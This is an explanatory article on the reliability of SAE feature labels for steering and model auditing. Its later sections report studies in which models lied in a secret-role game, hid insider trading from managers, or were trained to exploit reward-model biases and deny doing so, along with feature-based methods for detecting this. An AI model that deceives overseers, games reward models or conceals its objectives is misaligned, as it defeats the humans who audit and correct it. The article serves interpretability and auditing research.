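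The prompt used for Gemma Scope 2 gives the explainer fewer instructions, relies more on its judgment, and also shows it the promoted tokens. The twenty most recent labels on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* are mostly short and plausible, such as "browser developer tools" and "legal representation". One is just "M", for a feature whose example is about consensual non-monogamy and its abbreviation, CNM. The feature may respond to that letter, but few people would find it by searching. Another label runs to hundreds of words because the explainer wrote out its reasoning, including the instruction to use between 3 and 20 words, and the program saved all of it as the label. A length check would have caught this, so at least some labels apparently go online without one.

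According to the guide, only some labels have scores, which go up to 100 and are calculated with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The guide doesn't list the dictionaries that have them. Feature 1191's page shows "No Scores" in place of a score.

Users can vote for a label, write their own or request another from a language model. The guide describes no way to delete or edit a wrong label, and feature 471's oldest label remains on the page below the four newer ones. Because a feature may have several labels, anyone who quotes one from Neuronpedia should also name its explainer.

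### A label belongs to one dictionary

Neuronpedia identifies a feature by its model, its SAE and its number. In Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*, for example, the name GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB stands for Bloom's SAE on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2. All three parts are necessary because the numbering is arbitrary, so feature 471 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 471 in another.

Labels cannot always be copied between two dictionaries for the same layer by matching up their features, because the dictionaries may contain different features. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. Delisle and Tan's results suggest the same.

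The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. To compare two dictionaries, they look for the numbering that makes them as similar as possible:

$$d(\mathbf{D}, \mathbf{D}') = \min_{P} \|\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{D}'P\|_F$$

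The columns of $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{D}'$ are the two sets of decoder directions, scaled to length one. $P$ is any reordering of the columns, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The distance is zero only if both dictionaries contain the same directions. Ghosh and colleagues make the same comparison for the encoders.

For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. This experiment varied the amount of training data, so its figures don't measure how many features two full training runs would share.

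The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the full SAE. Their labels scored higher than the full SAE's in many settings and lower in others, so the scores do not show that the features differ.

Two dictionaries can work equally well with different features. For example, one might have features in directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and another in directions $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$. Both pairs span the same plane, but a label that fits $\mathbf{a}$ need not fit either direction in the second pair. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data would make the dictionaries converge if there were only one best dictionary, apart from how its features are numbered, and certain other conditions held. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data may not help.

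They also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the features that change between training runs carry little information individually and together span similar spaces each time. This would make the changes less worrying, since the model's information would still be there, only divided into features differently. But this result is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's finding that the features that seem most important are especially unlikely to recur. In either case, carrying a label over to another dictionary requires a new search and new tests.

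### Labels in a finance paper

Applied work already uses labels from browsers. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at the bank Barclays, applied SAE features to credit risk, loan applications and stock prices. They searched Neuronpedia for "credit risk related" and "gender bias awareness", and presented the resulting labels as the model's features for these subjects. They also used feature 471 to steer a model's ratings of financial news.

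The paper describes its SAEs as Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on "Gemma-2B". But Gemma Scope covers the later Gemma 2 series, and the descriptions of features 471 and 3553 match Bloom's layer 6 SAE for the original Gemma 2B. If the paper used Bloom's SAE, readers who look up these feature numbers in Gemma Scope will find unrelated features.

In one experiment they trained a decision tree on feature activations to predict from news headlines whether a stock price would rise or fall. GPT-4o had labeled one of the important features, feature 3553, "names of places or locations", and they concluded that location-related terms play a role in the prediction. With GPT-4o mini's label, the same tree would have seemed to show that economic negotiations play a role. The label doesn't affect the tree's predictions, but it changes the explanation, which was the reason for using features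 instead of an ordinary classifier.

Another experiment used labels to decide when a model's answers about finance might be unreliable. Tatsat and Shater ranked features by their average activation, then read the labels to check that the selected features were about finance. The top fifteen included features whose labels were about website administration and cholesterol-lowering drugs. Perhaps those features respond to something broader than their labels describe, or perhaps some of the text was about drug companies, but the labels aren't enough to tell which.

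They chose two features with financial labels. If these made up less than 20% of the total activation while the model was answering, the system looked up financial documents and answered again. By their figures, the feature labeled "phrases related to financial terms and information" accounted for about 86% of the pair's average activation, so the system depended heavily on that one label being right.

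The only demonstration is a question about the deadline for filing Form 8-K, which American companies use to report major events. The activation fell below the threshold, so the system looked up the rules. The answers before and after the lookup both gave four business days as the usual deadline. The documents added detail and a source, but the example doesn't show the features detecting an error. It also shows that an answer plainly about financial regulation can score low on features with financial labels.

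For loan applications, Tatsat and Shater chose features by their activity on invented sentences containing bias, then measured what proportion of each text's active features belonged to this group. Three biased texts scored between 0.36 and 0.41, while two neutral texts, about matters such as income and credit score, scored 0.25 and 0.28. The features were called "bias-related" because of the sentences used to find them, but they made up at least a quarter of the active features on the neutral texts, so many of them probably respond to loan applications in general.

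## Choosing features to steer by their labels

To make a model write more about a concept, a user can search a feature browser's labels for that concept and raise the matching feature. This works if the label describes what the feature does to the model's output. But most labels describe the text that activates the feature, and raising the feature may not make the model write more of that kind of text.

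### From a label to a steered answer

Suppose someone wants a model to bring baseball into its answers. They search for "baseball", pick a feature from the results, choose a strength, run the model on some ordinary instructions, and judge the answers. The steering itself adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activation vector at each token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

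Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original vector and $\alpha$ is the strength, which is negative if the aim is to suppress the feature. Templeton and colleagues used a variant that fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$. If its normal activation on the token is $f_i(\mathbf{h})$, this amounts to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \big(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{h})\big)\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

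so the two versions agree on every token where the feature is normally off.

If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, tried 14 strengths. A language model marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, and it is 0 if any of them is 0:

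$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes some answers scored this way. With an "alcohol" feature raised, Gemma 2 9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer got full marks for concept and instruction but 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. With a "China" feature raised, the model gave a guide to Beijing when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. That answer got full marks for concept but scored 0 overall because it ignored the question.

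### What a feature responds to and what it causes

An input label describes the text that activates a feature, and an effect label describes what the feature does to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that the two can differ greatly. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activates on the word "primary", so a correct input label is easy to write. They gave the model the words "She saw a" and strengthened the feature. At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it wrote "school" repeatedly, with an occasional "primary". The later layers apparently processed the text as if the previous word had been "primary", and predicted what usually follows it.

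The tokens that one feature in layer 22 promotes are all forms of "hair", but "hair" is not among the tokens that activate it most strongly. When steered with this feature at a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". An explainer that reads only the activating passages might not mention hair, and a label search for "hair" would then miss the feature.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Raising it makes the model write words associated with reputation. It activates where such a word is likely to come next, but those places have no simple property in common, and its detection score was only 0.6. To write a good input label, the explainer would have to work out how the model predicts these words, whereas for an effect label it only has to identify them in the output. Paulo and colleagues expect this advantage to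 matter more as models become more capable, because it will be harder to work out how the models make their predictions.

To test whether a label describes a feature's effect, they introduced intervention scoring. The model continues each prompt $x$ twice, once normally ($y_x$) and once with the feature raised ($y'_x$). A scorer then computes how probable the label $z$ is after each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid y'_x) - \log p(z \mid y_x)\big]$$

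For example, if the label "words about reputation" has a probability of one in a million after the normal text and one in ten thousand after the steered text, that prompt contributes $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature easy to describe, because the model just repeats one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

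The intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose activations were harder to describe tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe. The comparison uses two labels for each feature, an input label scored by fuzzing and an effect label scored by intervention, so it doesn't show whether a good input label predicts what steering will do. It does suggest that discarding features with low fuzzing scores will remove some that have clear effects.

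*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had earlier tested this more directly, using the same explanation for both purposes. It treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron carries the concept in the model's computation, and tests that claim by intervening on the neuron. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 neurons had "little to no causal efficacy". Labels for SAE features could do better, since single neurons usually mix several concepts.

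One remedy is to include the feature's effect in its label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes two ways of describing a feature by its output and compares them with the usual method, which uses the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The paper tests how well each description predicts the feature's activations and its effects. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, but in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither did alone. A combined label also makes a feature easier to find, because it can match a search for either the feature's input or its effect.

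Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret a feature from its weights alone. The encoder weights show which tokens tend to activate it, and the decoder direction shows which tokens it promotes. They count a feature's promoted tokens as coherent if the top ten are close in spelling and meaning and the feature strongly favors a few of them. By this test, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B had coherent promoted tokens. The exact shares depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

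They then switched off some of the features that passed, each on a passage where it was active. The model's raw score for the feature's top promoted token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For features of similar size without a coherent list, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13. So for about a quarter of the features, a list of promoted tokens could serve as an effect label that takes little compute to produce. Many of the others may affect the model in ways such a list doesn't show, for instance by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to.

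The list of tokens a feature promotes can be misleading even when it is coherent. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn its final vector back into tokens, so the tokens that an early-layer feature seems to promote may just be the ones it responds to. This would explain why the "primary" feature's promoted tokens are all forms of "primary", although raising the feature mostly produces "school".

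### Testing a feature's effect in one run

Arad and colleagues propose a quick test that would have caught the "primary" feature. They take the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most, give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and raise the feature strongly. Then they look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

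$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. A token with a high probability always ranks near the top, so the score is nearly the same as the increase in $p$. The "hair" feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. A separate input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among its 20 promoted tokens. Here "primary" scores 0.82 and "hair" scores 0.

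Among 100 random features scored from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A few features scored high on both, but they steered oddly. One of them promoted the token "contact" most, but raising that feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

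Next they steered with each feature and counted how many of the 20 or so generated tokens were on the feature's list. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4. The average was higher in later layers, at about 0.8 without a filter, and filtering still raised it.

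This test is close to circular, because the output score measures whether the promoted tokens become more likely and the count measures whether they appear. Neither uses the label, so a feature could pass the filter and still push the model toward words unrelated to its label. People who choose features by label need a test of whether steering produces what the label describes.

### AxBench: steering toward the label

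Wu and colleagues took their targets from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. They sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and treated each label as a concept that the model should work into its answers. For the SAE method, they raised the feature with that label. The other methods used only the label's text, to write a prompt or generate training examples. The table gives average scores out of 2.

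| Method | How it steers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Training adds a small set of weights to the model | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training learns one direction per concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
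| SAE | Raises the feature that has the label | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen from examples | Raises the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as steering with the labeled SAE feature. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept, using half of the test instructions to choose it and the other half to score, so a poor choice of strength does not obviously explain the gap.

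But the comparison puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because every method has to produce what the label describes. If a label misdescribes its feature, prompting is unaffected, but the SAE method amplifies a feature that has little to do with the target. The SAE's low score therefore depends on the quality of the labels as well as the features. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are partly responsible, and say they are often about single tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

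The last row shows the result of choosing features that better match the concept on the input side. Wu and colleagues generated text with and without each concept and measured how well each method could tell the two apart, where chance is 0.5. Features chosen by label averaged only 0.695, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.914. When they instead used examples to pick the best detector in the dictionary, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This is the clearest evidence here that input labels are a poor guide to a feature's effects.

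Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using their output score as a filter. Rows two to four of the table show their results, and the other rows show results from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
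| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a nearly threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered result with the original test. Their own run without a filter already showed much of the gain, and they attribute that part to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with that run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, repeating the test changed the score more than the filter did.

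The filter removes concepts as well as features, so the filtered averages cover only the labels whose features passed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the labels. The only feature labeled for a particular concept may fail the test. The output score is still useful to someone who wants to steer toward that concept, because it shows in a single run that the feature probably won't work.

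### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Instead of using an explainer, Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 of the site's forums, on subjects from cooking to law, through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They counted a feature as predicting the tag if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and tried shares from 5% to 95% to find the best one.

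They measure the match with a calibrated F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts on which the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ is the number on which it wrongly predicts the tag, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. With $w = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary F1 score, which depends on how common a tag is. The weight $w$ corrects for this by treating every tag as if it appeared on one post in a thousand.

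Because $\pi_0$ is so small, wrong predictions also lower the score a lot. For a tag that appears on 100 of 10,000 posts, each wrong prediction counts about ten times. The two features below are invented.

| Feature | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 10 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Broad | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The calibrated score ranks the narrow feature above the broad one, while the ordinary score does the reverse. Jørgensen and Hansen think the calibrated ranking suits their data because users often leave out tags for side topics. A post about applying for a PhD might mention Europe without being tagged for it. A strict score favors features that are active through much of a post, so passing mentions matter less.

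They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best pairs of features and tags. When they steered with these pairs, tags from several forums raised the SAE's score to about the level Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, though prompting still did better. The method also worked on a layer and on forums not used for tuning, but it did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

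Several things changed at once, so the gain doesn't all come from better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen point to their choice of a separate steering strength for each feature, and write that AxBench used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues, who wrote AxBench, say they chose a strength separately for each concept. The two studies therefore differ less than Jørgensen and Hansen describe, though the newer one chose among more strengths and used 20 instructions per feature instead of 10.

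Jørgensen and Hansen found that the features their method selects steer better than randomly chosen ones, even without the output-score filter. The test used the old Neuronpedia labels as targets for both groups, so the difference can't come from the new tags. It may still come partly from the old labels, because a feature with a clear topic is easier for an explainer to describe, and the selected features may have had better labels to begin with.

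The scores for including the concept also suggest that the new labels fit the features' effects. Prompting scored much higher than steering on this measure with Neuronpedia's labels, but only slightly higher with the tags as labels. Most of prompting's remaining lead comes from the scores for fluency and for following the instruction, which don't depend on the label.

The tags were probably easier targets too, since prompting also scored higher with them than with Neuronpedia's labels. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long phrase about a kind of token. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the tags for which they had found a well-matched feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer toward 500 sampled labels per layer. Jørgensen and Hansen's scores therefore show how well the best matches steer, but they don't measure how often one can find a feature for a concept one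 needs.

This freedom may explain why choosing features by their activity worked here but failed in AxBench. The difference may also come from how each study measured activity. Wu and colleagues picked the best detector by a feature's highest activation on any token, which can favor features for single words. Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of tokens on which a feature was active, which favors features for whole topics. Topic features may steer better.

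*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. An SAE may split one concept among several features. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the target behavior tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including these neighbors. Choosing only the feature with the best-matching label would leave them out.

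The judge also makes mistakes. With a "Spain" feature raised, the model wrote its code comments in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a "training" feature raised, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge again gave it 0. Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect feature steering to replace prompting, because it damages the model's other abilities. They see it mainly as a way to check whether a label is right, and some audits also use it this way.

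### The same feature at another strength

All the tests so far are meant to find the strength at which a feature works best, but the feature may do something else at other strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied this in three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B). One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers that began with sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at every strength, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

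| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The model's own vectors at this layer have an average length of about 1,577. Raising this feature to +500 to get more disclaimers would have produced far fewer. The model instead wrote in a contemplative voice, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Introspective words became about 25 times as frequent, rising from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

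Most of these contemplative answers were barely coherent. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-token phrases, compared with 89 without steering. A standard check for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row flagged none of the steered answers. Steering did reduce disclaimers, but most of the resulting answers barely qualify as a second voice.

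The coherent example comes from Gemma 2 2B, where a feature with a similar label was suppressed rather than raised. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. These answers were about as varied as normal text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but by their own figures most answers had both. One would expect suppressing such a feature to reduce disclaimers, but nobody could have predicted the "we" from the label.

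Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether any change of this size would disturb the model in the same way, but they tested this for a different effect. They suppressed three Qwen features together, the disclaimer feature and two others with labels about philosophy of mind and wonder. In 7 of 72 answers, the model then wrote recipes or repair instructions with meaningless codes in place of the content, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". They also added 50 random directions, scaled to distort the model's vectors about equally, and found such codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers. So the size of the change alone doesn't explain the codes, which also depend on the directions changed. The test covered only the codes, so it doesn't show that the contemplative voice or the "we" is specific to the disclaimer features.

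It is also unclear how common such changes of voice are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features for similar changes and found no convincing case. But Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths where its style changed, so the screen could easily have missed some. They took their labels from the model's answers to their own prompts. An explainer given passages from a large body of text might have produced a broader label, because those passages might have included the contemplative writing too.

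## Using labels in audits for hidden objectives

Unlike someone who wants to steer a model toward baseball, an auditor often doesn't know what to look for, because the model may have an objective that nobody has described, and may deny it when asked. Labels are attractive because they let an auditor read in plain English what is active inside the model, including things it leaves out of its answers. But a wrong label is harder to notice when nobody knows what the objective is.

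### Where an audit relies on labels

Auditors use labels in four main ways.

| Workflow | How the auditor finds features | What the label decides |
|---|---|---|
| Label search | Searches the labels for a suspected trait | Which features the auditor sees, and what their activity seems to mean |
| Activation ranking | Lists the features most active on odd responses | Which features on the list seem worth following up |
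| Comparison | Measures which features differ between two models or two kinds of answer | How the auditor describes the difference |
| Auditing agent | Gives a language model a tool that returns labels | Nearly everything the agent learns about the features |

A wrong label can cause the first workflow to miss a feature and an auditor to skip it in the next two, as with the television feature labeled "on". An agent that receives only labels can't check them against passages.

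### Searching for deception

Deception is an obvious trait to search for. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with labels about deception are active when a model lies. They adapted a social game with secret roles. The model reads a transcript of five finished rounds and learns that it leads the minority party, which wins if the other players elect the model president. Another player then demands to know the model's party. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

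All 38 models lied at least once. They were prompted to play ruthlessly to win, so this isn't evidence that they lie spontaneously, but the test only required a clear lie.

The researchers then searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". They found features for deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news, among others. These features stayed inactive in most examples of lying, both in the game and in selected transcripts from an earlier study where a model playing a stockbroker hid insider trading from its managers. Only a feature labeled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

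Even that feature may respond to the game rather than the lie, since the game is about secret roles. One could check by giving the model the same transcript with the opposite role, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. If the feature is just as active, it doesn't detect lying.

The features' inactivity doesn't prove that their labels are wrong, either. The label "deception and betrayal" may correctly describe a feature for text about deception, such as a novel's account of an affair. A model that writes "I am a Liberal" is deceiving someone, but the sentence isn't about deception. It may be a mistake to expect a feature for text about deception to activate whenever the model deceives someone.

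DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to use steering to stop the lying. They used Goodfire's dashboard for Llama 3.3 70B and a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 features with labels about deception, scheming, identity and similar subjects, on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1. With the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both ends of the scale. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard was working.

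Suppressing a feature changes nothing if the feature is already inactive while the model lies. The researchers found most deception features inactive in Gemma but ran the steering experiment on Llama, so we can't tell whether the Llama features were inactive too. If they were, that would explain why suppressing them failed to prevent lying, and the failure wouldn't be a second piece of evidence.

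There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Raising a feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which a search for deception or honesty would not have found, produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.

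They had more success when they ignored labels. They gave models 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and looked for the features whose average activation differed most between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. Plots of the activations separated the two groups fairly clearly. But in the dictionary for the smaller of two Llama models, the features that separated them best had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". Responses that place an order usually contain a quantity and refusals usually don't, so the labels suggest that these features may detect the order itself rather than anything about ethics.

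All of these results are preliminary. The researchers had no budget for computing, and for most models they ran too few games to draw statistical conclusions.

### Ranking features on odd responses

Activation ranking suits an auditor who has noticed strange answers but can't explain them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a public copy of a model with a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate the original model in a 2025 blind audit.

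The objective is to get high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as higher scores for unnecessary decimal places or movie recommendations. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploit the biases, and finally to deny doing so. The finished model also exploited biases that they had left out of the second stage. It almost never admitted to exploiting the biases under automated questioning.

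For the SAE analysis, the researchers used Goodfire's dictionary, which had not been trained on this fine-tuned model. They ran the model on its training prompts, summed each feature's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, was active wherever the model exploited a bias in its answers, including when it put a country's population in parentheses, wrote needless decimals, recommended a movie or urged the user to vote. The feature was also active on the invented documents about reward models.

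In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues describe this feature as related to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses reward models. But when they checked the feature in the original Llama model on a large set of ordinary chats, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms as well as machine learning.

An explainer that read those ordinary chats would probably have written a label about technical writing, and an auditor reading through 20 labels would have had little reason to examine that feature. The researchers recognized it because they had planted the biases and could see the feature fire on them. An auditor who didn't know the biases would have to notice that a population figure, a movie recommendation and an appeal to vote have something in common, which is possible from the passages but much harder from the label. The researchers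 are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### Labels inherited from the original model

We might call feature 30277's label inherited. Training a dictionary for every new model is expensive, so auditors often apply one that was trained and labeled on the original model to a fine-tuned version. The feature's weights stay the same, but its input activations have changed.

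Suppose fine-tuning changes a token's activation vector from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$. The feature's activation becomes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i + \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}\right)$$

On movie recommendations, a feature for technical text might have a value of −0.5 before the ReLU, so it is off. If fine-tuning adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that raises this value by 2, the feature activates at 1.5. It does so because $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ happens to point partly in the same direction as the feature's encoder weights, even though the recommendation is no more technical than before. The dictionary was trained before the new behavior existed and has no feature for it, so the behavior can only show up through features with older labels.

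Fine-tuning can also change a feature's effect, because it alters the layers that read the feature's direction. The same text may activate the feature as before, while the model responds to the feature differently. The feature's effect label would then be wrong, even though its input label would still be correct.

Most inherited labels probably remain accurate after light fine-tuning. Using the same dictionary for both models also lets an auditor run one text through both and see which features changed. Collecting passages from the fine-tuned model and writing new labels for the few that did takes little work.

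### Comparing concealment with confession

In a follow-up to the replication, an independent researcher compared features both between two kinds of answer and between two models. The data were 3,573 pairs of answers, in which one answer concealed the model's objective and the other revealed it. The researcher fed the answers to the fine-tuned model, averaged the activation vectors over all the tokens of each answer, and passed the average through the SAE. The researcher then tested each of the 65,536 features for a difference.

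So many tests produce false alarms. If all of them were valid and no feature really differed, about 65 features would still have a p-value below 0.001. The researcher therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

Forty-three features passed, and all were more active on concealing answers. The count may be wrong, because one feature listed as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is above the threshold. The write-up also describes paired tests, which use the fact that both answers belong to the same prompt, but the published code runs a test for independent groups.

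The result also depends on which tokens are averaged. When the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the answer alone, the differences disappeared. This is expected, because both answers follow the same conversation, and the shared tokens dilute the difference. If the answer makes up a fifth of the tokens, the difference between the two averages shrinks to a fifth.

Averaging the vectors before applying the SAE also makes the method more likely to find features for general style. A feature that responds weakly to the tone of the whole answer stays active in the average, but one that fires strongly on a single word of a long answer can drop to zero.

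Finally, the researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama model. The table shows how much higher the average activation was on concealing answers. The last feature was consistently more active on them but didn't pass the correction.

| Feature | Fine-tuned model | Original model | Researcher's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 | – |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 | Generic AI self-description |
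| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 | Appreciative deflection |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 | – |

Both models were given the same text, and the original model has no planted objective, so any difference in the original model must come from the wording of the answers. Wording accounts for about half the difference for feature 53054, and feature 57634 separates the answers even better in the original model. Feature 33404, which the researcher did not name, is the only one of the four whose whole difference seems to come from fine-tuning, so it is the most interesting to an auditor.

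The name "appreciative deflection" goes beyond the evidence. Answers that activate this feature strongly often begin with praise, such as "That's an excellent question", and then move on without revealing anything. But "praise for the question" would describe the openings just as well without implying a motive. The researcher calls these names shorthand and makes no causal claims, since the study included no steering. A reader who sees only the name in a list of findings could easily take it as evidence that the model was avoiding the question.

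### Giving labels to a small auditor

An auditing model can read far more labels than a person. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether labels help such a model guess a secret. They trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- a version of Gemma 2 9B that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it
- a version of Gemma 2 9B that answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another copy, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender
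- a version of Llama 3.3 70B that obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt but won't reveal what it says

All the labels were inherited. The researchers took those for Gemma from Neuronpedia and those for Llama from Goodfire, and applied them to the fine-tuned models. To choose which features to show, they gave each one a score that favors features that are active on the selected tokens but rare in general:

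$$\text{score}(i) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\right) \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

$S$ is the set of selected tokens, and $d_i$ is the feature's density. At equal activation, a feature with a density of 0.1% scores three times as high as one with a density of 10%. This weighting removes many features for punctuation and common words without using their labels.

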